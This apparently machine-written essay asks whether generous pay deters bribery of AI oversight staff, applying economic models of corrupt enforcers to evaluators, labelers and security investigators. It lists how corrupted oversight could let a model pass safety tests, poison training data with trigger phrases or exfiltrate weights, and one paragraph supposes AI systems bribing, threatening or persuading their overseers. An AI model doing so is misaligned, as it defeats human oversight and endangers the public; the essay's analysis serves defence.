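# Can generous pay protect AI oversight staff from bribery and insider threat?

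## Who oversees AI systems, what they are paid, and what a bribe could buy

Oversight staff check, train and guard artificial intelligence systems. Evaluators test what a model can do before its release. Red-teamers attack it to find its weak points. Data labelers write and grade the examples it learns from, and security staff watch over the company's computers, offices and other employees. Some of these people work for AI companies and some for governments, while most labelers work for contractors. Each of them has access to something an outsider might want. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with legitimate access harms the organisation, for money or any other motive.

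Generous pay is one proposed protection against bribery. Economists have argued since the 1970s that well-paid police officers and inspectors have more to lose by taking a bribe. The argument also applies fairly well to people who decide whether a model has passed a safety test. It applies less well to the people overseeing AI systems today who earn $15 an hour on contracts that may end at any time, or who already own several million dollars in shares.

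### Inside the laboratories

Evaluators and red-teamers at the leading developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, see a model before the public does. They know which tests it has to pass, they often handle versions without the usual safeguards, and the decision to release it rests partly on their reports. A corrupt evaluator could therefore help a model pass by leaving a dangerous ability out of a report or running an experiment too weak to find one. They could also sell the test questions, so that a developer can train a model to answer them, or a working method for getting around a model's refusals. Many more employees could leak plans, such as a release date or the design of the next model.

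The most valuable thing a bribe could buy is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Whoever copies them can remove the model's safeguards and run it where the developer cannot switch it off. A red-teamer may have no access to the weights, since querying a model through an interface does not require it, but an engineer who maintains the servers does.

These are well-paid jobs. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), Anthropic was offering salaries in the mid to upper $200,000s in July 2026 for analysts who police misuse of its models in areas such as explosives, nuclear weapons and financial scams. OpenAI was advertising a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

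Salary is often the smaller part of total pay. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year, based on the company's prospectus. Of that quarter's $1.7 billion, $1.1 billion was share awards, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. The rest covers wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax, and comes to roughly $450,000 a year per employee. These are averages for the whole company, and a misuse analyst may well get less.

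Employees have also accumulated shares. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put the holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. That average is a poor guide to what the typical employee holds, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. The total may also include the seven founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each. If it does, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million. Recent recruits presumably have much less.

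Security staff have a different kind of access. One job listing, Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*, offers $245,000 to $305,000 a year to someone who will sort through automated alerts, analyse security logs and conduct sensitive interviews with employees, and who can operate "independently with minimal oversight". A bribed investigator could be paid to ignore an alert or to warn a colleague that an inquiry has begun. Most other safeguards against bribery depend on somebody noticing it, so one corrupt investigator lowers the risk of being caught for everyone else who takes money.

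### Government evaluators

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), do much of the outside testing. Anthropic names both among the organisations that have tested its models, along with METR, an independent evaluation group.

Their staff may know the secrets of several developers at once. In a job listing for cyber specialists, CAISI describes close work with AI companies and the US national security community. A corrupt evaluator in such a post could give the company under test a favourable finding, or tell one company about another's unreleased model. A foreign state might pay to learn what the US government believes AI models can do in hacking. It might also pay to learn this about biology, since CAISI recruits people to test biological models too.

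Governments pay these people much less than the laboratories do. NIST's listing for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, which closed in February 2026, gave a pay range of $121,785 to $197,200. The top of that range is below the bottom of the range for Anthropic's investigator. In London, the AI Security Institute's listing for an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its red team gave a range of £65,000 to £145,000.

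Even that is generous by British civil service standards. The AI Security Institute's advertisement for a *Cyber Security researcher* offers £65,000 to £75,000 at Level 3, of which only £35,720 is base salary. The next level up pays £85,000 to £95,000 on a base of £42,495. An allowance for technical talent makes up the difference, so the government already pays these evaluators about twice their base salary or more, presumably to compete for recruits rather than to keep them honest. Security vetting requirements vary by role, and the institute does not vet for every post.

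### Contractors and data labelers

Mercor, a San Francisco company, places tens of thousands of professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language account of this workforce, describes a Mercor contractor it calls Katya. To take the job, she had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, then passed their work to reviewers. Managers referred only to "the client" and never told her whose model she was training.

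A corrupt labeler could poison training data. The labeler might give high marks to answers that recommend one product, or to answers that comply with harmful requests containing an odd phrase, and a model trained on enough of these marks could learn either behavior. But one labeler among hundreds has little influence, and later reviewers may throw out the bad work. A briber who does not know which contractors serve which laboratory will also struggle to find the right person to approach. A corrupt contractor could more easily leak the tasks, which reveal what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model.

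Pay in this group has no typical rate. At the high end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. One such listing, OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), offers a lawyer $140 to $400 an hour to review legal documents and evaluate a model's answers. But the rate depends heavily on the platform. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another.

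Ordinary labelers earn far less. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance. The sample is small, and a union and an advocacy group conducted the survey, but other reporting also describes low pay. Rojas's *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (October 2025) reports that Anthropic told the news agency AFP it requires rates of at least $16 an hour for its labelers, and describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that labelers in Kenya often make just a few dollars a day.

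The median American data worker in that survey earns about one fifty-seventh of the average cost of an Anthropic employee. Twenty such workers together earn about $452,000 a year, slightly more than the top salary for OpenAI's single researcher on biological and chemical risks. An outsider who needs many labelers to make poisoning work could perhaps afford to bribe that many.

Contract work can be insecure even at a high hourly rate. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the same insecurity among experts paid $150 an hour or more. Rojas reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs in September 2025 at GlobalLogic, a contractor that helps train Google's Gemini models, after several had complained about pay and conditions. The threat of dismissal deters people less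 when their work may end next week anyway. This is the main reason to treat contractors separately from laboratory staff, even when the contractors earn more per hour.

### Which kinds of corruption money could prevent

In bribery, an outsider offers an insider money or some other benefit in return for misusing their access. In extortion, the insider demands payment under threat, as when an evaluator threatens to fail a sound model unless its developer pays. In coercion, an outsider threatens the insider with violence, the arrest of a relative or the exposure of a secret. People would call some of this extortion too, but the useful distinction is who makes the threat. An ideological leaker asks for nothing and hands over files out of conviction, perhaps because the company seems reckless or because they think the technology should belong to everyone.

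Higher pay could plausibly reduce bribery, extortion by insiders, and theft by employees who look for a buyer afterwards, since all three are done for gain and put the job at risk. It does little to prevent ideological leaking, because a person who leaks for a cause is already willing to give up their career. Higher pay helps against coercion when an outsider is exploiting an employee's debt, but not when the leverage is, for example, a brother in a foreign prison. Sudden wealth may even attract blackmailers.

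People who might bribe oversight staff want different things. A competitor would value plans, training methods and weights, though it can often get the knowledge legally by hiring someone who has it. Criminals might want a model without safeguards, or a way around an existing model's safeguards. The developer whose model is being tested has the most obvious reason to pay for a pass on a safety test. States may want all of these, and they can threaten as well as pay. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff, and warns of applicants who seek jobs under false identities. A higher salary offers no protection against an applicant who joins to spy.

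AI systems are the newest potential bribers. A system that can send messages and control money could in principle offer staff a payment, threaten them or persuade them. A human briber must first find the right employee and arrange a private conversation, but evaluators and labelers already exchange messages with AI systems all day as part of their job.

### The question and the cost of the alternatives

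If an employer raises the pay of someone in one of these jobs and changes nothing else, including their access, does the chance that somebody corrupts them fall, and by how much? Would the same money buy more protection if spent on stricter vetting, narrower access, closer monitoring, or a rule that two people must approve each sensitive action? A pay rise can also change who applies for the job, which may help or harm and needs separate evidence.

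By a rough estimate, a 10% pay rise for all of Anthropic's staff would cost about $680 million a year at the company's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay the salaries of nearly 2,500 insider risk investigators at the middle of the advertised range, in a company of 5,300 people. Raising pay only for the few employees who can access the model weights would cost far less.

Raising pay would cost less in total for labelers. GlobalLogic has about 1,400 raters on its contract with Google, according to The Nation. If they earned the median from the American survey, doubling their pay would cost about $32 million a year. The same money could hire about 115 investigators, or one for every twelve raters.

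## Theory: how high pay is supposed to deter bribery

The economic case for paying enforcers well comes from Gary Becker and George Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), which discusses police officers, inspectors and others who can take money to ignore violations. Their answer, as quoted in Aidt's survey *Economic Analysis of Corruption*, was to "raise the salaries of enforcers above what they could get elsewhere". High pay deters bribery only if the enforcer stands some chance of being dismissed and would lose income by moving to the next-best job.

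### The no-bribe condition

Take an evaluator who earns a wage of w this year for honest work. Somebody offers a bribe of b for changing a test report. With probability p the employer finds out, and the evaluator loses both the job and the bribe and earns the outside wage, v, somewhere else. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out, and the evaluator has the wage and the bribe together. On average a corrupt evaluator therefore receives

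pv + (1 − p)(w + b).

Honesty pays at least as well if w is no smaller than this. Multiplying out the brackets and moving the wage terms to one side gives

p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p)b.

On the left is the loss from dismissal, weighted by the chance that it happens. On the right is the bribe, weighted by the chance of getting away with it. Dividing both sides by p gives the no-bribe condition:

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

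Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) sets out the model in this notation. The left side is now the wage premium, the part of pay that an employee would lose if dismissed. The fraction on the right is the odds of escaping detection. If the employer catches one bribe-taker in ten (p = 0.1), the odds are nine to one, so the premium has to be nine times the bribe. At p = 0.5 the premium has to equal the bribe, and at p = 0.9 a ninth of the bribe is enough.

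The calculation assumes a person who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, and so values a certain $100 the same as a 50% chance of $200. Many people are not like this. In Aidt's version, some officials refuse any bribe, perhaps for moral reasons, and the rest do whatever pays best. An employer who can't tell them apart has to pay both groups the premium, so much of the money may go to people who would have refused the bribe anyway.

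### Bribes the employee keeps, and further penalties

It is easier to take back a job than to take back money, which the employee may have spent or moved abroad. If the bribe stays with the employee even after detection, corruption yields b for certain, plus v with probability p or w with probability 1 − p. The condition becomes

w − v ≥ b/p.

The required premium is larger than before by b, whatever the value of p. That increase is proportionally small when detection is unlikely (at p = 0.1, the premium rises from nine times the bribe to ten) but large when detection is likely (at p = 0.9, it rises from 0.11 times the bribe to 1.11 times). Even if detection is certain, a premium is still needed here, because a briber can offer more than the job is worth.

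Now suppose that detection also brings a penalty worth F, such as a fine or the money value of a prison term. The two conditions become

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p − F if the employee forfeits the bribe, and

w − v ≥ b/p − F if the employee keeps it.

Each dollar of penalty replaces a dollar of premium. In Aidt's example, an official caught taking a bribe forfeits it and pays a fine of the same amount. If the chance of detection is above one half, the government then needs to pay no premium. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) treats prison as an outside wage of zero, which puts the whole salary at stake. Someone who earns $300,000 and could earn $280,000 elsewhere loses $20,000 a year if dismissed, but $300,000 for each year in prison.

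Penalties also have limits, because a labeler with no savings cannot pay a large fine and a court requires stronger evidence than an employer needs to dismiss someone.

### From one year to a career

A person who loses a well-paid job loses the premium for every year they would have stayed. Let A be the value today of one dollar a year over that period. At an interest rate of 5%, A is about 5 for someone who expects to stay six years. A is smaller for someone who plans to leave soon or who gives little weight to the future.

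Dismissal now costs A(w − v), and the yearly premium needed to deter a single bribe falls to

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/(pA).

If the employee keeps the bribe, the right side is b/(pA). An evaluator with A = 5 needs only a fifth of the premium that the one-year model requires. This helps much less with contractors whose work may end within days, because their A is close to zero.

The formula also implies that the necessary premium rises without limit as retirement or a planned resignation approaches, because A falls towards zero. An evaluator working out a notice period has little to fear from dismissal, unless the next employer hears about it and withdraws its offer.

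Olken points out that an official who expects lucrative chances for corruption later also has a reason to keep the job, and so to steal less today.

### Entry fees, bonds and pensions

Wage premiums are expensive, and Becker and Stigler proposed a way for the employer to recover the money. In the simplest version, the employer sells the job. If a post carries a premium of b(1 − p)/p, applicants should be willing to pay up to that amount for it. An employee who pays that much earns no more overall than they would elsewhere, but they can recover the fee only by staying honest and collecting the premium.

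In the career version, as Aidt describes it, a new official posts a bond equal to b(1 − p)/p, the temptation that the job presents. The official then earns the ordinary salary plus interest on the bond each year, and receives a pension worth the same as the bond on retiring. An official caught taking a bribe loses the job and the pension.

For a bribe of $1 million, a detection probability of 0.5 and interest of 5%, the bond is $1 million, the yearly premium is $50,000 and the pension is worth $1 million. The employer can invest the bond, pay the premium from the interest and return the capital as the pension, so the scheme costs the employer nothing beyond the ordinary wage. An honest employee does as well as if the bond had been in a savings account. The scheme also solves the end-of-career difficulty, because the remaining premiums and the pension are together worth $1 million every day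 of the career, including the last.

At p = 0.1, the same bribe requires a bond of $9 million. Aidt notes that recruits may be unable to raise the money. Anthropic's richest early employees could, but an ordinary labeler could not post a bond large enough to be useful.

If people could post bonds without limit, employers would have almost no reason to watch them. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) models a company that pays the ordinary wage, spends nothing on monitoring and demands a bond so large that even a slight chance of losing it keeps everyone honest. Becker had likewise argued in 1968 that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment.

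In practice, companies do monitor their workers, and they rarely require bonds. Dickens and colleagues found that about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983. Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. Akerlof and Katz (1986) note in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* that bonds were unusual enough for a newspaper to report it when the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants $250 to $1,000 for a training course.

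New employees' lack of cash cannot be the only limit on bonds. As Dickens and colleagues argue, companies could still take whatever money they have, or pay them nothing at first. An employer holding a $1 million bond also has a motive to invent an offence and keep the money. Even if forfeited bonds went to charity, the employer could still threaten forfeiture to extract longer hours or lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubted that the risk of such abuse explained the typical company's behaviour, and put more weight on legal limits to penalty clauses and on the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. Whatever limits the bond, the employer then has to pay a wage premium, spend money on monitoring, or do both. Olken similarly concludes that high entry fees would encourage governments to fire people without cause, so they cannot let detection fall to zero.

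Deferred pay seems to be a gentler form of bond, but it takes years to build up. The employer pays new staff less than they are worth and long-serving staff more, and anyone dismissed forfeits the pay held back. Akerlof and Katz compare the unpaid wages to a trust fund, and unvested shares resemble one too. An employer who holds back $100,000 a year needs ten years, ignoring interest, to build up the $1 million bond in the example above, so the newest recruits have the least to lose.

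In Akerlof and Katz's basic model, where the worker keeps the gains from misbehaving, the employer's best option is to fill this gap with its own money. The total premium over the career is again b/p, the gain divided by the probability of detection. If workers discount the future more heavily than the company does, the cheapest schedule is a steady yearly premium plus a lump sum at retirement, as in Becker and Stigler's scheme but without the bond.

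In their model, monitoring should also be heaviest for new employees and can ease as the trust fund grows, and recruits belong in jobs that are easy to monitor. For an AI company, this would mean keeping recent hires away from the model weights at first, whatever their salary.

### When every employer pays well

The wage premium depends on what other employers pay. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, applied the argument to ordinary workers who might slack off. If dismissed workers can immediately find equally good jobs, dismissal doesn't punish them, so everyone slacks off. One company can prevent this by raising its wage, but its competitors have the same reason to raise theirs, which removes the premium. At the higher wage, however, companies hire fewer people. Dismissed workers then risk unemployment, so the threat of dismissal deters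 slacking even though every company pays the same.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition closely resembles the one for bribes that an employee keeps. Let e be the yearly gain from slacking, q the yearly rate at which the employer detects it, r the interest rate and s the rate at which people leave for other reasons. To deter slacking, the job must be better than unemployment by at least e(r + s)/q a year. The term 1/(r + s) corresponds to A. With interest at 5% and 15% of staff leaving each year, A is 5. If people leave at a rate of 95% a year, it is 1. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that someone who will have to leave anyway might as well cheat.

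AI laboratories compete for the same people. If OpenAI matches every rise at Anthropic, the outside wage goes up with the salary, and even very high pay may contain hardly any premium over it. But Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that dismissal carries no stigma. A laboratory that learned an evaluator had been dismissed for taking a bribe would presumably not hire that person, so the outside wage after a proven bribe could be far below the market rate. This depends largely on whether the old employer tells anyone. If a company lets a suspect resign quietly to avoid publicity, its high pay loses most of its deterrent effect.

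Government evaluators who could move to an AI laboratory have a negative wage premium, because laboratories pay so much more. Dismissal can still hurt them if it also closes off the laboratory job, or if they value the public work for its own sake.

### An imaginary evaluator and an imaginary labeler

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator with A = 5 receives a bribe offer of $1 million, and then one of $50 million. A labeler with A = 1 receives an offer of $2,000. Both would lose the bribe and their job if the employer found out, but would face no other penalty. At p = 0.1, the yearly premium needed to deter the evaluator from taking the first offer is $1 million × 0.9/(0.1 × 5), or $1.8 million.

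| Who receives the offer, and how much | Yearly premium needed at p = 0.1 | Yearly premium needed at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, $1 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Evaluator, $50 million | $90 million | $10 million |
| One labeler, $2,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| 50,000 labelers, $2,000 each | $900 million | $100 million |

A laboratory could afford to pay an evaluator in a sensitive post $200,000 a year more than a competitor would. It might even manage a premium of $1.8 million for a handful of people. No employer will pay an evaluator a $90 million premium every year, and $10 million is hardly more realistic. If the evaluator could keep the bribe, the premiums needed to deter the $1 million offer would rise from $1.8 million to $2 million and from $200,000 to $400,000.

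For the labeler, an extra $18,000 is about 80% of the median pay in the American survey of data workers, and an extra $2,000 is about 9%. The employer does not know whom the briber will approach, so it has to pay the extra to all 50,000 labelers. A briber who needs twenty labelers spends $40,000 once, while deterring that briber through pay alone costs the employer $900 million a year at the lower detection rate.

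Raising the probability of detection from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the bill by $800 million a year, or $16,000 per labeler. If the employer can achieve this for less, through a measure such as having a second person grade a sample of each labeler's work, it should do so before raising anyone's pay. For the evaluator facing the $1 million offer, the saving is $1.6 million a year, enough for the salaries of nearly six investigators at the middle of Anthropic's advertised range. The model doesn't show whether six investigators could raise the probability of detection that far.

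### How pay, detection and the size of the bribe interact

Bris and colleagues turn the one-year condition around and solve for the bribe that an official would demand. Doing the same for a career gives the largest bribe that a premium can withstand:

b = A(w − v)p/(1 − p).

If the imaginary evaluator earns a premium of $200,000 a year, it protects against bribes of up to about $10,000 when the detection rate p is 0.01, about $111,000 when p is 0.1, $1 million when p is 0.5 and $9 million when p is 0.9. The same premium therefore protects against bribes 81 times as large at a detection rate of 0.9 as at 0.1. The effects of pay and detection multiply, so a company that already catches most bribe-takers gets far more protection from a pay rise than one that catches few.

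When p is zero, the premium deters nobody, because nobody ever loses it. Pay could still help, though. Rasmusen (1992) proposed that a better-paid worker wants extra money less and so gains less from stealing, which would hold even if nobody were watching. An evaluator with several million dollars in shares may not think a $50,000 bribe is worth taking. But this effect depends on what the person already has and wants, which an employer can observe much less easily than a salary.

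Raising the chance of detection has a larger effect than raising the pay premium by the same proportion. Doubling the premium doubles the largest bribe it can deter. Doubling the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies that bribe by 2.25, and doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies it by six, because the employee becomes more likely to lose the job and less likely to enjoy the money. But detection probably gets harder to improve as it rises. Dickens and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of monitoring adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. An employer with no access logs and no second reviewer can probably improve detection cheaply, while one that already has both may deter more bribery by spending the same money on higher pay.

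The chance of detection also depends on how honest everyone else is. Olken gives a simple case in which p equals the share of officials who are honest. If one official in ten is corrupt, p is 0.9 and a premium of one-ninth of the bribe is enough to keep the next official honest. If half are corrupt, the premium must equal the bribe, and if nine in ten are corrupt, it must be nine times the bribe. A salary that keeps an honest office honest can therefore be too low to reform a corrupt one. A temporary pay rise or crackdown can have a permanent effect if it lowers corruption far enough for colleagues to start catching one another.

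Detection can also reduce what bribers are willing to offer. In Aidt's model, the briber weighs the gain from the corrupt act against the penalty they would face, and spends part of the money on keeping the deal secret. For example, a developer might gain $10 million from a false pass on a safety test but have to pay a $20 million fine if caught. At p = 0.3, the expected fine is $6 million, so the developer would spend at most $4 million on the bribe. If keeping the deal secret costs half of that, the evaluator receives $2 million. At p = 0.5, the expected fine equals the gain, so the developer offers nothing.

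A foreign intelligence service faces no such fine, and it may value a set of model weights at far more than $10 million. The required premium rises in direct proportion to the bribe, so raising pay deters the smallest bribes first. In Bris and colleagues' model of officials who issue permits, higher pay likewise leads corrupt officials to demand larger bribes, so applicants stop paying for minor permits and bribe only for valuable ones. A premium that a laboratory could realistically afford for oversight staff might stop a criminal who has $50,000 to spend on a way around a model's safeguards, but a state with $50 million to spend on the weights could still outbid the laboratory.

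## Theory: why higher pay may fail

The no-bribe condition assumes that the bribe has a fixed size, that the employer can afford the premium, that the outsider offers money and makes no threats, and that employees care only about income. Economists have questioned all of these assumptions.

### Bribers can raise their offers

Suppose an evaluator will accept no less than m for a false report, and the report is worth B to the briber. If B is larger than m, both sides gain from any price in between. Let k be the share of that gap that the evaluator wins by bargaining. The bribe is then

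b = m + k(B − m).

The evaluator's premium deters bribes up to the minimum, m. As in the earlier example, m is about $111,000 for a premium of $200,000 a year and a detection probability of 0.1. If the report is worth $1 million to the briber and the two sides split the gap between m and that value evenly, the bribe is about $556,000. Doubling the premium raises m to $222,000 and the bribe to $611,000. The employer therefore spends another $200,000 every year to raise a one-time bribe by about $56,000.

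A briber who valued the report at only $150,000 would have made a deal before the pay rise but would give up after it. Higher pay therefore prevents some bribes and makes the rest larger.

Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution. This inspector earns a reward for each unit of pollution reported, so the results apply to salaries only by analogy. Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016), in *The microeconomics of corruption*, give a version in which the factory owes a tax of T per unit, the inspector's reward is r per unit, and a detected bribe costs the inspector a penalty of F per unit. The two can agree on a bribe if

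T(1 − p) > r + pF.

A higher reward raises the lowest bribe the inspector will take, until no bribe is acceptable to both sides. But Mookherjee and Png found that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. This is probably because a corrupt inspector searches for pollution in the hope of a bribe, and searches less when bribes become less profitable. They still concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it.

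The best reply to this objection is that a higher price still deters some bribers. Larger bribes are probably also harder to hide.

### A premium can cost more than the harm it prevents

Besley and McLaren (1993), in *Taxes and Bribery*, asked what a government should pay its tax inspectors if some are honest by nature and the rest will take bribes whenever they profit from it. An efficiency wage satisfies the no-bribe condition, so even dishonest inspectors refuse bribes. A reservation wage only matches the outside wage. With a reservation wage, both kinds apply, and the dishonest ones take bribes until they are caught. Some of their replacements are honest, so the share of honest inspectors slowly rises.

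Besley and McLaren call the cheapest option a capitulation wage. It is lower than what inspectors could earn elsewhere and attracts only people who expect to take bribes. Firing a corrupt inspector is pointless at this wage, because the replacement will be corrupt too. The government should choose the wage that raises the most tax after administrative costs, and under some conditions that is the capitulation wage.

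AI companies face a similar calculation. In the earlier example, the pay premium needed to deter $2,000 bribes among 50,000 labelers was $900 million a year at a detection probability of 0.1. If outsiders approach 1% of the labelers each year and a fifth of those would accept, the premium prevents 100 bribes a year, at a cost of $9 million for each bribe prevented. One corrupt labeler seems unlikely to do that much damage.

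Paying ten evaluators a premium of $1.8 million each costs $18 million a year. If the premium eliminates a one-in-ten chance each year that one of them sells a false report, it is worthwhile when such a report would do more than $180 million of harm. That much harm seems plausible for a dangerous model. But much of it would fall on people outside the company, so a company that counts only its own losses may pay its evaluators less than the public would want.

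One reply is that corrupt oversight may be worth nothing. Burguet and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and Verdier (2000) in which corrupt inspectors demand money from clean and polluting firms alike. Inspection then gives firms no reason to be clean, so the government should either pay inspectors enough to keep them honest or not hire any. An evaluator who sells passing results could be worse than no evaluator, because people would trust the results.

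### Threats against the job

An outsider can also threaten an employee. *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both bribes and punishment to influence officials. If the outsider threatens to get the employee fired, perhaps through a false complaint or by exposing an old offence, a wage premium can strengthen the threat.

Let h be the probability that an evaluator who refuses will lose the job. An evaluator who complies loses it with probability p, the chance of detection. Let C be the money value of any other reason to refuse, such as conscience or the fear of prosecution. Even without a bribe, the evaluator gives in if

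(h − p)A(w − v) > C.

When h is greater than p, a higher premium makes refusal more costly. With A = 5, h = 0.5, p = 0.1 and a premium of $200,000, the left side is $400,000, and doubling the premium raises it to $800,000. When p is greater than h, the left side is negative and the premium helps the evaluator to refuse.

An employer can therefore keep the benefit of high pay by making such threats hard to carry out. For example, it could require an independent review before any dismissal and protect staff who report a threat or confess to an old offence.

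Higher pay does not make threatened violence any less harmful to the victim, although it gives them more to lose by complying. But if high pay makes bribes expensive, criminals may turn to violence instead. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that they did so when politicians' pay rose. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, threats also discourage able people from seeking public office.

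### Fairness and need

According to George Akerlof and Janet Yellen's fair-wage hypothesis, people who earn less than they think is fair reduce their effort in proportion to the shortfall, while pay above the fair wage does not increase effort further. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (1997), in *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, apply the idea to civil servants, who may take only enough in bribes to bring their income up to a fair level. They add that the public may excuse bribe-taking by badly paid officials and stop cooperating with the police, which lowers the chance of detection.

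A labeler who works 29 hours a week at $15 an hour and thinks $20 would be fair is short by $7,540 a year. If the fair-wage account is right, raising their pay to $20 removes the motive for taking bribes, even if nobody is watching. The no-bribe condition, by contrast, required a premium of up to $18,000. On the fair-wage account, a further raise to $25 would have no effect, nor would an extra $100,000 for an evaluator who already considers $300,000 fair.

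Whether pay seems fair depends on whom employees compare themselves with. A government evaluator may look to staff at AI laboratories, and a recent recruit at Anthropic may look to a colleague with $100 million in shares. Raising one group's pay can therefore create a grievance in another. Financial needs also vary. An emergency loan may help an employee with gambling debts or a sick parent more than a general pay rise would, even though the pay rise costs the employer far more.

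These predictions differ sharply from those for people who simply maximise their income. Potential bribes may be many times a civil servant's salary, in which case moderate pay rises should hardly affect such people. The tests in *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* could not settle which account is right. In either case, an employer has to worry about its least scrupulous employee as well as the typical one. Fair pay would not stop an evaluator who would take $1 million whatever the salary, even if only one in fifty were like that.

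### Who applies for the job

Someone who cares only about money and expects no bribes will apply for a job if it pays at least as much as they could earn elsewhere (the outside wage). Someone who expects bribes will accept less. If the outside wage is $250,000 and a corrupt applicant expects to make $50,000 a year from bribes, a salary of $210,000 attracts only corrupt applicants. At $250,000, honest people start to apply. Raising the salary to $400,000 attracts more people of both kinds, but doesn't obviously increase the share who are honest.

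This changes if some people value the work itself. An evaluator who could earn $300,000 at a laboratory but accepts $190,000 from the government may value public service at $110,000 a year. They might also want secrets to sell, or experience that leads to a better job. Raising the government salary to $300,000 would attract honest people who are less committed to the work, and they may be easier to corrupt than those who came for the mission.

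One argument for higher pay is that a larger pool of applicants gives the employer more choice. Dickens and colleagues suggest that higher pay may attract applicants who are better in ways an employer cannot observe directly, and may fill vacancies faster. But they also report that some industries use background checks, psychological tests and lie detectors to screen out likely thieves, so those employers evidently do not rely on pay to do this. Pulejo and Querubín attribute the effect of higher pay in their study to changed behaviour by politicians already in office, and find no sign of better selection. A pay rise can also improve recruitment only as jobs become vacant.

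### Why employers still monitor

In theory, large bonds make monitoring almost unnecessary, but Dickens and colleagues found that American companies in the 1980s watched their staff closely, even for small offences. Companies checked every expense claim, although the theory recommends checking a few and punishing cheats severely. The share of Fortune 1000 companies that used undercover security agents rose from 10% in 1974 to 50% in 1983. Even so, employees were stealing an estimated $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

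Legal limits on penalties are a better explanation for companies' close monitoring than a wish to avoid punishing innocent people. Dickens and colleagues doubted the latter explanation, partly because workers fought the introduction of more accurate computer monitoring. American and English courts refuse to enforce contract penalties that exceed the harm done, so an employer may be unable to keep a large bond posted by a worker. But courts have traditionally let employers dismiss a dishonest worker, even one who loses more in future pay than the employer lost from the offence. Employers can therefore penalise dishonesty more easily by ending a worker's wage premium than by keeping a bond.

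Dickens and colleagues suspected that people's reactions to harsh punishment matter most. Managers are reluctant to impose penalties that seem out of proportion, and honest workers may resent an employer who threatens them with such penalties. This could also weaken the effect of very high pay. A colleague may hesitate to report an evaluator for breaking a rule if doing so would cost the evaluator $10 million in unvested shares.

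The chance of detection would then fall as pay rises. At a detection probability of 0.2, a premium of $200,000 deters an evaluator with A = 5 from taking bribes of up to $250,000. If doubling the premium to $400,000 makes colleagues so reluctant to report that the probability drops to 0.1, the larger premium deters bribes only up to about $222,000.

None of this rules out paying a premium. Two private security specialists quoted by Dickens and colleagues called a good salary the most important control against employee theft. But taking the premium back through the entry fees that Becker and Stigler proposed could weaken loyalty, since workers may be loyal partly because of what the employer has already given them. The fees might also seem unfair, as most households in a survey thought it unfair to auction a job among qualified candidates.

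### Paying for each violation found

Becker and Stigler also proposed a scheme that "rewards success" (quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, 2021), which they preferred to penalties for corruption. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes how it would work. Private individuals or companies would investigate offences, prosecute the offenders and keep the fines. If they lost a case, they would pay the defendant's legal costs. An enforcer who stands to collect a $1,000 fine has no reason to accept a bribe of less than $1,000, and the offender has no reason to offer more.

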